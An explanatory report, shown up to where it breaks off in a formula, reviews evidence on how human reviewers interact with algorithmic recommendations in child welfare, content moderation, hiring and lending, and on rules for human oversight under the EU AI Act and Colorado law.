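Without the tool, teams were about 19 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with the same score. The difference was largest among children with scores below the median, at about 43 points. With the tool, the difference fell to about 2 points. The human workers were the main source of the racial gap here, and the score appears to have corrected their decisions.

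Only 170 of the children, or 3.6% of the sample, were Black. Dividing them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in some groups. The result also depends on how one identifies Black children. The county had no record of race for 29% of the sample, and the main analysis counted these children as not Black. Adding race information from hospitals cut the estimated reduction in the low-score gap by almost half, and it was no longer significant. Across Black children of all scores, the reduction in investigations was 13 points, which was also not significant. The safest reading is that the tool probably did not increase investigations of Black children in this county and may have reduced them considerably.

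The evidence on health gaps is even weaker. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but the 2026 revision attributes this to an error in how a statistical command handled the data. The estimates still suggest that the tool reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by more than half, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

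The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one by selecting the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. They had to guess the outcomes for children whom the algorithm would have treated differently from the workers, and their guesses favoured the algorithm. They assumed that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have done just as well without the visit. Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, although the difference was not significant.

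The simulation needs fewer assumptions to estimate who would face investigation. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when workers used the tool than under the algorithm alone, though some of the estimates were imprecise. Grimon and Mills separately asked whether the county should require an investigation at the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers had screened out, later harm was far above average in the control group but close to average when workers had seen the score, so a mandatory rule would have added little once workers had the tool.

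### What caseworkers say about the scores

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show that a team can look at a risk score and carry on much as before. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. Random assignment of teams determined for which reports caseworkers looked up a score, which they did after discussing the case and reaching a provisional view.

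The score changed the decision only twice, and both times a high score moved the team towards an investigation. Overall, scores and decisions were not significantly related. Caseworkers found middling scores useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." They welcomed scores that matched their view and never questioned them, but looked for reasons why the tool was wrong when a score did not match.

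Some of these reasons were good. Caseworkers argued that the tool gave too much weight to old problems that the agency had already investigated, and that it lacked information about a recent divorce or who was now living with the child. Other reasons were mistaken, as when several workers assumed that parents' criminal records, which the model did not use, had raised the score.

This habit of questioning only unwelcome scores could protect a family from a biased tool, but it could also let a biased worker dismiss a useful correction. Eiermann and colleagues did not test for racial gaps, so it is unclear from their study which happened more often. The study covers an early period in one county, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

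### Why the results differ from the courts

Allegheny's results differ from those of Kentucky's bail decisions partly because the tools differ. In Kentucky, following every recommendation would have produced only a small racial gap, so overrides could easily widen it. In Allegheny, a rule based on high scores would have produced a wide gap, and almost any departure from that rule would have narrowed it. Compared with its own past, though, Allegheny looks much like Virginia, where the statewide racial gap in sentences also showed no measurable change.

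Another part may come from geography. Most of the unequal effect in Kentucky arose because judges in whiter counties were more likely to follow the recommendation. Each child-welfare study covers a single county, whose screeners share the same policy and limited supply of investigators, so none could have detected a racial gap caused by differences between counties. A statewide study of screening tools might find one.

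Workers may also have more useful information beyond the model's inputs than judges do. A caller's description of a fresh bruise bears directly on whether to visit a child. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the extra information available to most bail judges made their decisions less accurate. The designers of Colorado's model deliberately left out the new allegation, and workers knew what they were expected to add.

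Teamwork is also a plausible explanation, because a worker who relies on a stereotype has to defend the decision to colleagues. In the Colorado trial, the tool reduced some health gaps more when the team was larger. However, the county did not assign team sizes at random. The racial gap did not widen in Allegheny either, where a caseworker and a supervisor handled each report.

Voluntary use seems less likely to be the main difference, since Kentucky's judges could also reject a recommendation with a couple of words. The timing of the score may matter more. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, and their discussions changed. In Douglas County, teams saw it when they had nearly made up their minds, and they then agreed with it or explained it away. No study has directly compared the two arrangements, but an agency could do so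 by randomly assigning each report to have its score shown before or after the team's discussion.

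## How does bias among human reviewers affect content moderation?

Deferral is more literal on social media platforms than in courts or child-welfare agencies. A classifier scores each post. The platform removes posts that almost certainly break its rules, leaves up those that almost certainly don't, and sends uncertain posts to human reviewers, along with many that users have reported. The reviewers' decisions then help train the next version of the classifier, which can learn to repeat their mistakes.

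The clearest evidence that reviewers' bias affects content moderation comes from research datasets. Crowdworkers labelled posts in African American English as offensive unusually often, and classifiers trained on their labels did the same. On working platforms, the best-documented problem is that reviewers often don't know the language or dialect of the posts they judge, which can cause the same mistakes even when the reviewers aren't prejudiced.

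Outsiders cannot easily tell how many posts human reviewers decide. EU law requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision and to publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the records with the reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but recorded no decisions as fully automated.

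### No later outcome to check

No later event settles whether a post was offensive, whereas a court can check whether a defendant it released was rearrested. Researchers usually treat the majority vote of several annotators as the correct answer, although annotators often disagree. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), pairs of crowdworkers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.30 when the question was whether the tweet offended them personally.

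A gap in removal rates between groups may come from biased reviewers or from one group breaking the rules more often, and it is hard to tell which. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing what annotators know about a post and seeing whether their labels change, or by asking people from the community that uses the words to judge the post.

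### The Davidson dataset

In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues released 24,783 labelled tweets, which researchers still use to test hate-speech classifiers and deferral systems. Davidson's team found the tweets by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech, and at least three crowdworkers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. About 77% were classed as offensive but not hateful. Pesenti and colleagues used tweets from this dataset to study deferral, and *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) used it to test a system that chooses among several reviewers.

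Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of tweets from their vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive (r = 0.42). Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on their labels classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. On a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, the equivalent figures for an "abusive" label were 26.0% and 4.5%.

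The classifier's overall accuracy on the Davidson data was nevertheless higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Crowdworkers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that called nearly everything in the dialect offensive would usually match their labels. If an audit compared only accuracy, the classifier would appear to serve speakers of the dialect better. Even the 46.3% may be too low, because the test treated the crowdworkers' labels as correct.

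Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), two of whom had helped create the dataset, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. With all five sets, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Some of this disparity may come from how researchers collected the tweets, since a search for slurs also finds people using them affectionately.

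### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether annotators were part of the cause. They collected five new labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

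| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first rating, but only information about race significantly reduced the second. The text was the same in every condition, so many of the original labels depended on what annotators assumed about the author.

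The experiment can't show that the new labels were more accurate. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, but Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that others wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that this kind of prompt can strengthen annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. The labels became more lenient on average, but a reviewer who dislikes Black people could become harsher after learning an author's race.

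### Annotators' identities and beliefs

A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined which annotators make these judgements. In it, 641 American crowdworkers rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs.

The higher participants scored on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.57), a correlation that accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservative participants also found the posts less racist (r = −0.44). Race mattered less than these beliefs, with Black participants giving the posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness and white participants giving them 3.59.

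The effects were much smaller for African American English. Participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist (r = 0.09), but their beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these ratings and did not significantly predict ratings of offensiveness. Black and white participants' ratings did not differ significantly. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 more varied posts. Conservative participants rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, but participants' race again made no detectable difference.

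Hiring more Black reviewers might therefore help posts in African American English less than expected, and reviewers' knowledge of the dialect may matter more. The figures also suggest that racist beliefs would affect reviewers' decisions to leave up attacks on Black people more than their decisions to remove harmless posts by Black users. An audit of wrongful removals alone would miss most of the effect of those beliefs.

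A model's scores can match some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other participants. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this analysis as a pilot.

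These participants gave their own opinions, whereas professional reviewers have to apply a written policy. A policy should reduce the influence of personal beliefs, but probably doesn't remove it. Some of the datasets with bias against African American English were labeled by annotators who had detailed definitions to follow. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) also cites earlier research that found similar biases in experts and crowdworkers.

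### Reviewers who don't know the dialect

Meta commissioned a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to review its moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. In its 2022 report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users, and had more often failed to remove posts that broke its rules in Hebrew than in Arabic.

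Reviewers were only part of the explanation. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and its rules on terrorist organizations affected Arabic posts more. But BSR also thought Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Wrongful removals left "strikes" on users' accounts, which made their other posts less visible, and the strikes remained unless the user appealed. BSR relied partly on internal data it could not publish, and it noted that nobody knew what the correct removal rates would have been.

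In a passage quoted by The Intercept (2022), BSR's review suggests that the classifier may have reproduced errors that reviewers made "due to lack of linguistic and cultural competence". This would be an example of the retraining problem on a working platform, but BSR identified it only as a possible cause and did not measure it.

In its final update on the recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It expects fewer errors but published no figures. Citing limited resources, Meta also decided not to track how common hate speech is against each protected group, so outsiders can't use that data to check whether one group gets less protection than another.

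Some moderators review posts in dialects or languages other than their own. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) draws on interviews with moderators and users about four languages or groups of dialects. Tunisian moderators could receive posts in Gulf Arabic, and Kenyans handled most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Some moderators reviewed Tamil posts in machine translation without knowing the original language. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a survey in which English speakers reading translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native Mandarin speakers.

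Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 30 to 40 seconds per item, which leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. These moderators increasingly label training data as well, so their misunderstandings can spread to the automated tools.

Bias can also come from the policy, in which case even well-informed reviewers who follow it will make the same biased decision. Tamil users said platforms left caste-based harassment online because policies written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators said some abusive words stayed up because the Spanish version of the policy had no equivalent for them.

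### Language models as moderators

Platforms are starting to replace older classifiers with large language models that read the moderation policy as part of their instructions. Few platforms yet rely on these models alone, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026).

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight such models could recognize reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Each of the 300 posts contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five people from the relevant community. Across all three slurs, the models' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every model scored below zero, and the highest score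 was 0.04.

One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers had designed it for conversations with chatbots. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a moderation system often lacks this information. The models are older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer models may do better.

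Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results for four models and worsened them for two. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language didn't break the rules. But its estimated chance of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, and Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to general leniency rather than better understanding. The human annotators who received information about dialect could also have become more lenient overall without understanding the posts better.

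Models can also fail to protect a group. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models often missed subtle racial and gender bias. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured missed abuse and wrongful flags for five systems in eleven languages, using harmful and harmless posts that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the posts apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman script, so the gap between languages grew. An auditor who counted only wrongful flags could even conclude that a system was fairest in the language it understood worst, since a system that recognizes little abuse may flag very little.

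### Does escalation to people narrow the gaps?

Human review helps only if the model can identify the posts that need it. Chance and Chang ran each model three times on every post, and three of the models gave essentially identical explanations each time. A platform that escalated posts when a model's repeated answers differed would rarely send one to a reviewer if it used these models, even though the models were often wrong.

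The number of reviewers also matters. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Automated classifiers could not reliably separate hateful tweets from others, but they ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers starting with the tweets that had both high scores and high engagement.

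With the number of reviewers that Twitter reported, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. It gave English, French and German users meaningful protection but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets almost unmoderated. About 1,000 reviewers could prevent much of the exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many to achieve something similar, because the volume of posts and the accuracy of the classifiers differ between the two languages.

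Staffing does not make up for these differences. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that, per post, languages spoken mainly in the Global South had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. Escalating posts to human reviewers can therefore widen a gap in protection between languages even if every reviewer is unbiased.

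The simulation did not compare racial groups or reviewers with different beliefs. However, on average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. In the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues, participants with more traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (r = 0.25). Escalating these high-scoring tweets would therefore give reviewers many posts on which their own attitudes affect their judgement.

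### Should platforms average out disagreement?

Suppose 10% of annotators know a dialect and all of them consider a certain post harmless, while 60% of the others find it offensive. Overall, 54% call it offensive, so a classifier trained on the majority label would learn to remove it. If half the annotators knew the dialect, only 30% would call the post offensive and it would stay up. The label depends on who is in the pool, and *An Information Retrieval Approach* notes that speakers of African American English are underrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

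Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues argue that majority votes are inadequate for this reason. They suggest training models to predict how different annotators would respond, and recording annotators' backgrounds and attitudes. A model could then predict that most people would find a post offensive but most speakers of the dialect it is written in would not.

A platform that predicts how each annotator would judge a post must still decide what to do with the post. If it removes everything that at least half of the annotators are predicted to find offensive, it is using majority voting again. It could give more weight to the community that uses the dialect, but someone would have to decide who belongs to that community and what to do when its members disagree. Some disagreement also comes from prejudice. Participants with racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black posts as racist, and a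 platform has no good reason to give that view any weight.

Elswah and colleagues found that TikTok adapts some policies to regional norms, which can make moderation more sensitive to local culture but can also suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied in which region. A single global policy is easier to apply and may help a company resist government pressure, but it can miss abuse such as caste-based harassment.

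Platforms can take steps short of removing a post, such as showing it to fewer people. They could also keep each annotator's label and send posts that annotators disagree on to reviewers who know the dialect. This would not settle whose judgement should count, but a platform that stores only the majority vote can't later check whether the annotators who understood a post were outvoted.

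## Does human review stop a biased recommendation?

Lawmakers often count on a human reviewer to catch an automated system's mistakes, including discriminatory ones. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to face certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These rules protect people from a biased system only if reviewers can recognize bad recommendations and are willing to reject them. When researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this, hiring and lending professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

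### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and the courts. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias;
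- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system.

Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

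Automation bias appears in this list only as something to be aware of, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. It covers the overseers' own prejudice only through its general aim of protecting fundamental rights, which applies to discrimination from any source. None of the five abilities concerns an overseer's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. A manager who overrides a fair recommendation because the applicant is foreign is using a power that Article 14 requires him to have, although other laws forbid the discrimination.

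The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado will presume that a score influenced a decision if the reviewer saw it. The state's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers jobs, loans, housing, health care and several other areas. It applies to a tool only if the output "materially influences" a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

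The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 under which an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the reviewer, including that they independently analysed substantial information other than the output, had enough time to do so, and had the necessary expertise and authority. In an example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of this review, which it could not do if the manager had simply hired the first name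 on a ranked list.

If the tool influenced a rejection, the employer must explain its role to the applicant within 30 days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the employer to describe what any human reviewers did, for example that the tool's score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. Under the adopted rules, an applicant who asks for a human review must get one within 45 days, and the reviewer may not use AI for it.

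California's rules, which take effect on the same day, have a higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A score that an informed recruiter considers alongside an interview could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California.

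Colorado's presumption is the more realistic starting point, because a score can sway people even when they have other information. But the evidence that rebuts the presumption shows only that a review was independent, not that it was fair. The listed evidence includes decisions that went against the tool's output. A manager who overrode only the favourable scores of foreign applicants would have plenty of this evidence. The Kentucky judges who departed from recommended leniency more often for Black defendants were also exercising independent judgement.

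The presumption may also miss some kinds of influence. According to the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, the law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. A language model that summarizes job applications could sway a recruiter without producing a score, for instance by leaving out an applicant's best qualification.

The rules determine whether a tool is covered, not whether anyone discriminated. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Staney reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

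### Automation bias and selective adherence

A reviewer can fail through automation bias, following a machine when it is wrong, or through selective adherence, following it mainly when its advice fits a preference or stereotype. Suppose a hiring tool recommends rejecting 40 of every 100 applicants in both group A and group B. A reviewer who follows every recommendation will reject 40 from each group. A reviewer who confirms 60% of the rejections in group A and 90% of those in group B will reject 24 from group A and 36 from group B. Making the tool fair would make the first reviewer's decisions fair, but not the second's.

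Each failure requires a different experiment. Researchers test for automation bias by giving people wrong advice and comparing their errors with those of people who had no advice. They test for selective adherence by keeping the advice the same and changing the group of the person it concerns.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a biased AI gave misleading advice on one type of image. People who had the AI's help made more errors on that type than people without it. Error rates on the other types were close to zero, so the task was easy and the misleading advice caused the extra errors.

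Knowing that a system makes mistakes doesn't guarantee that a person will catch one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 82% of participants who received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice tended to find the AI more helpful (r = 0.43). Either could cause the other, but the correlation suggests that an organization shouldn't rely on reviewers' satisfaction to judge whether their reviews work.

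Experiments in the public sector offer less support for automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of them. This doesn't show that they resisted bad advice, since they may have followed both sources too readily.

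The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence. People were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

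Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. The Colorado caseworkers who questioned only the risk scores they disagreed with behaved similarly.

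### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested fair and discriminatory advice on professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a loan worth about €4, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender.

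The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do best at each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models were right for about 91% or 92% of applicants and the fair ones for 84.5%. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not set aside separate data for testing.

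The 1,411 professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of them, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic model. Those with advice saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan.

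The warning did not make people more sceptical of the generic model than of the fair one. Professionals were no more likely to follow fair advice than discriminatory advice, and they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed greatly.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model this bias disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

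Gaudeul and colleagues do not establish why the fair model affected gender bias but not nationality bias. One possible reason is that the professionals had said beforehand that nationality mattered more to them than gender. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, so an average across both countries can hide strong opposing preferences. A model that gives nationality no weight gives neither group a reason to change its preference.

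### How advice can matter when people mostly ignore it

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. This seems to conflict with their finding that the generic model turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A rate of 55% does not necessarily mean that the advice hardly mattered, even though it is close to the 50% that random choice would produce.

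The two findings are consistent because the generic model's errors were mostly in the same direction. Suppose professionals working alone choose the man in 47 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. A biased model then recommends the man every time, and they follow it in 55 pairs. They reject its advice 45 times but still choose 8 more men than before, which turns a slight preference for women into one for men. In the real experiment, the applicants also differed in other ways, and some of the agreement was coincidence. But the grades still had an effect after the analysis accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

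The example also shows that human review can reduce a model's bias without stopping it. The model alone would have chosen 100 men, and the professionals chose 55. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. That warning is fair compared with people working alone, who did not discriminate against women. Compared with letting the generic model decide, the professionals probably weakened its preference for men, but they did so by disregarding most of its advice, good and bad. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by following either model throughout, and they earned no more than the professionals without AI.

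The experiment is weaker evidence of selective adherence than some descriptions of it suggest. Gaudeul and colleagues write in a conference abstract that decision-makers were prone to endorse suggestions that matched their discriminatory preferences. But someone who ignores all advice and chooses men 60% of the time will agree 60% of the time with a model that favours men and 40% of the time with one that favours women. This difference looks like selective adherence, even though the advice had no effect.

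Evidence of selective adherence would have to show that advice changes people's choices more when it suits them. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. Similarly, the police officers' agreement with recommendations that matched their judgement doesn't show that the recommendations changed their decisions. Green and Chen's experiment with crowdworkers comes closer to a proper test because it measured how far each score moved people's estimates. It found that high scores moved estimates more for Black defendants.

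The Joint Research Centre experiment shows most clearly that the professionals failed to distinguish fair advice from discriminatory advice. This may be partly because they had little reason to try. They were paid for performance, and the generic model predicted performance better. In interviews with 13 of them, participants described their role as representing their employer and did not express a willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, which would make a bad recommendation hard to recognize even if they were trying to.

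### Harsh marks from an AI

If reviewers accept some kinds of error more readily than others, a system biased toward those errors can do more harm. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and gave it a new mark. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

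The main result concerns what Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|.

This gap is the size of a teacher's error, not a difference between groups of pupils. When the original mark was too harsh, the gap averaged 1.4 points for teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.6 for those who thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap for the colleague group. Without adjustment, it was about 14%.

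When the original mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the human label, which was not a significant difference. So teachers treated a lenient mark much the same whether it was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. They did not correct lenient marks better than harsh ones.

The harsh marks show automation bias in one direction, but a larger problem had nothing to do with AI. If every teacher had left the mark at 5, the gap would have been 3 points, so the teachers' reviews removed only about half of the error whatever the label. Suppose an AI wrongly takes 3 points from 30% of group B's pupils and 10% of group A's. Without review, group B loses an average of 0.9 points and group A loses 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If reviewers leave errors as large as those in the experiment and treat both groups alike, which the experiment did not test, the difference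 falls to 0.32 points with the AI label and 0.28 with the human label. Review would then remove nearly half of the bias even with the AI label, which would add relatively little to the remaining difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the AI label's effect to teachers who saw the AI as competent. However, teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between these teachers and others were uncertain. Even so, familiarity with technology does not necessarily make someone a better reviewer. Real marking is harder than this exercise because teachers are not given a list of the right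 answers, and they may rely on an AI more or less as a result.

### Biased advice about job applicants

In a more recent hiring experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely than the professionals in Italy and Germany had. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates' names and affiliations suggested they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

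This is much closer to automation bias than to selective adherence, because participants who had shown no overall racial preference followed the AI's racially biased recommendations. It also suggests that a fair recommender can make a large difference, at least for people without strong preferences. The 90% figure is a maximum, and the participants were not filling a real vacancy. They also had less information than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment, who saw applicants with different levels of education, income and interview performance, and who received an explicit warning about discrimination with the advice.

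When candidates are about equally good, a recommendation can settle the choice without looking wrong. A recruiter may have no reason to object to a single recommendation to interview a white applicant over an equally qualified Black applicant. If the tool favors the white applicant in 90 of 100 such pairs, the total makes the bias obvious, but a recruiter who reviews one pair at a time never sees it.

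## Can a model learn when not to defer to a biased expert?

A model can learn to keep the cases that a biased expert would probably get wrong, and in simulations it does this well. The combined system then makes fewer errors, but the gap between groups can still grow because only the group that the expert judges accurately benefits from the expert's help. Designers can add a penalty or a limit to control the gap. All of these methods require data on how the expert decided past cases and what the right decisions were, which courts and agencies often lack.

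### From a fixed cost to the expert's own errors

In rejection learning, the designer charges the model a fixed cost whenever it abstains. Training looks for the model that minimizes the following sum over all the training cases:

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × c.

Here s is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers, the loss measures how wrong an answer is, and c is the fixed penalty for abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and c is 0.2, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 20%, no matter who decides the case next.

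Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the expert's own loss on the case, plus an optional charge c′ for each deferral:

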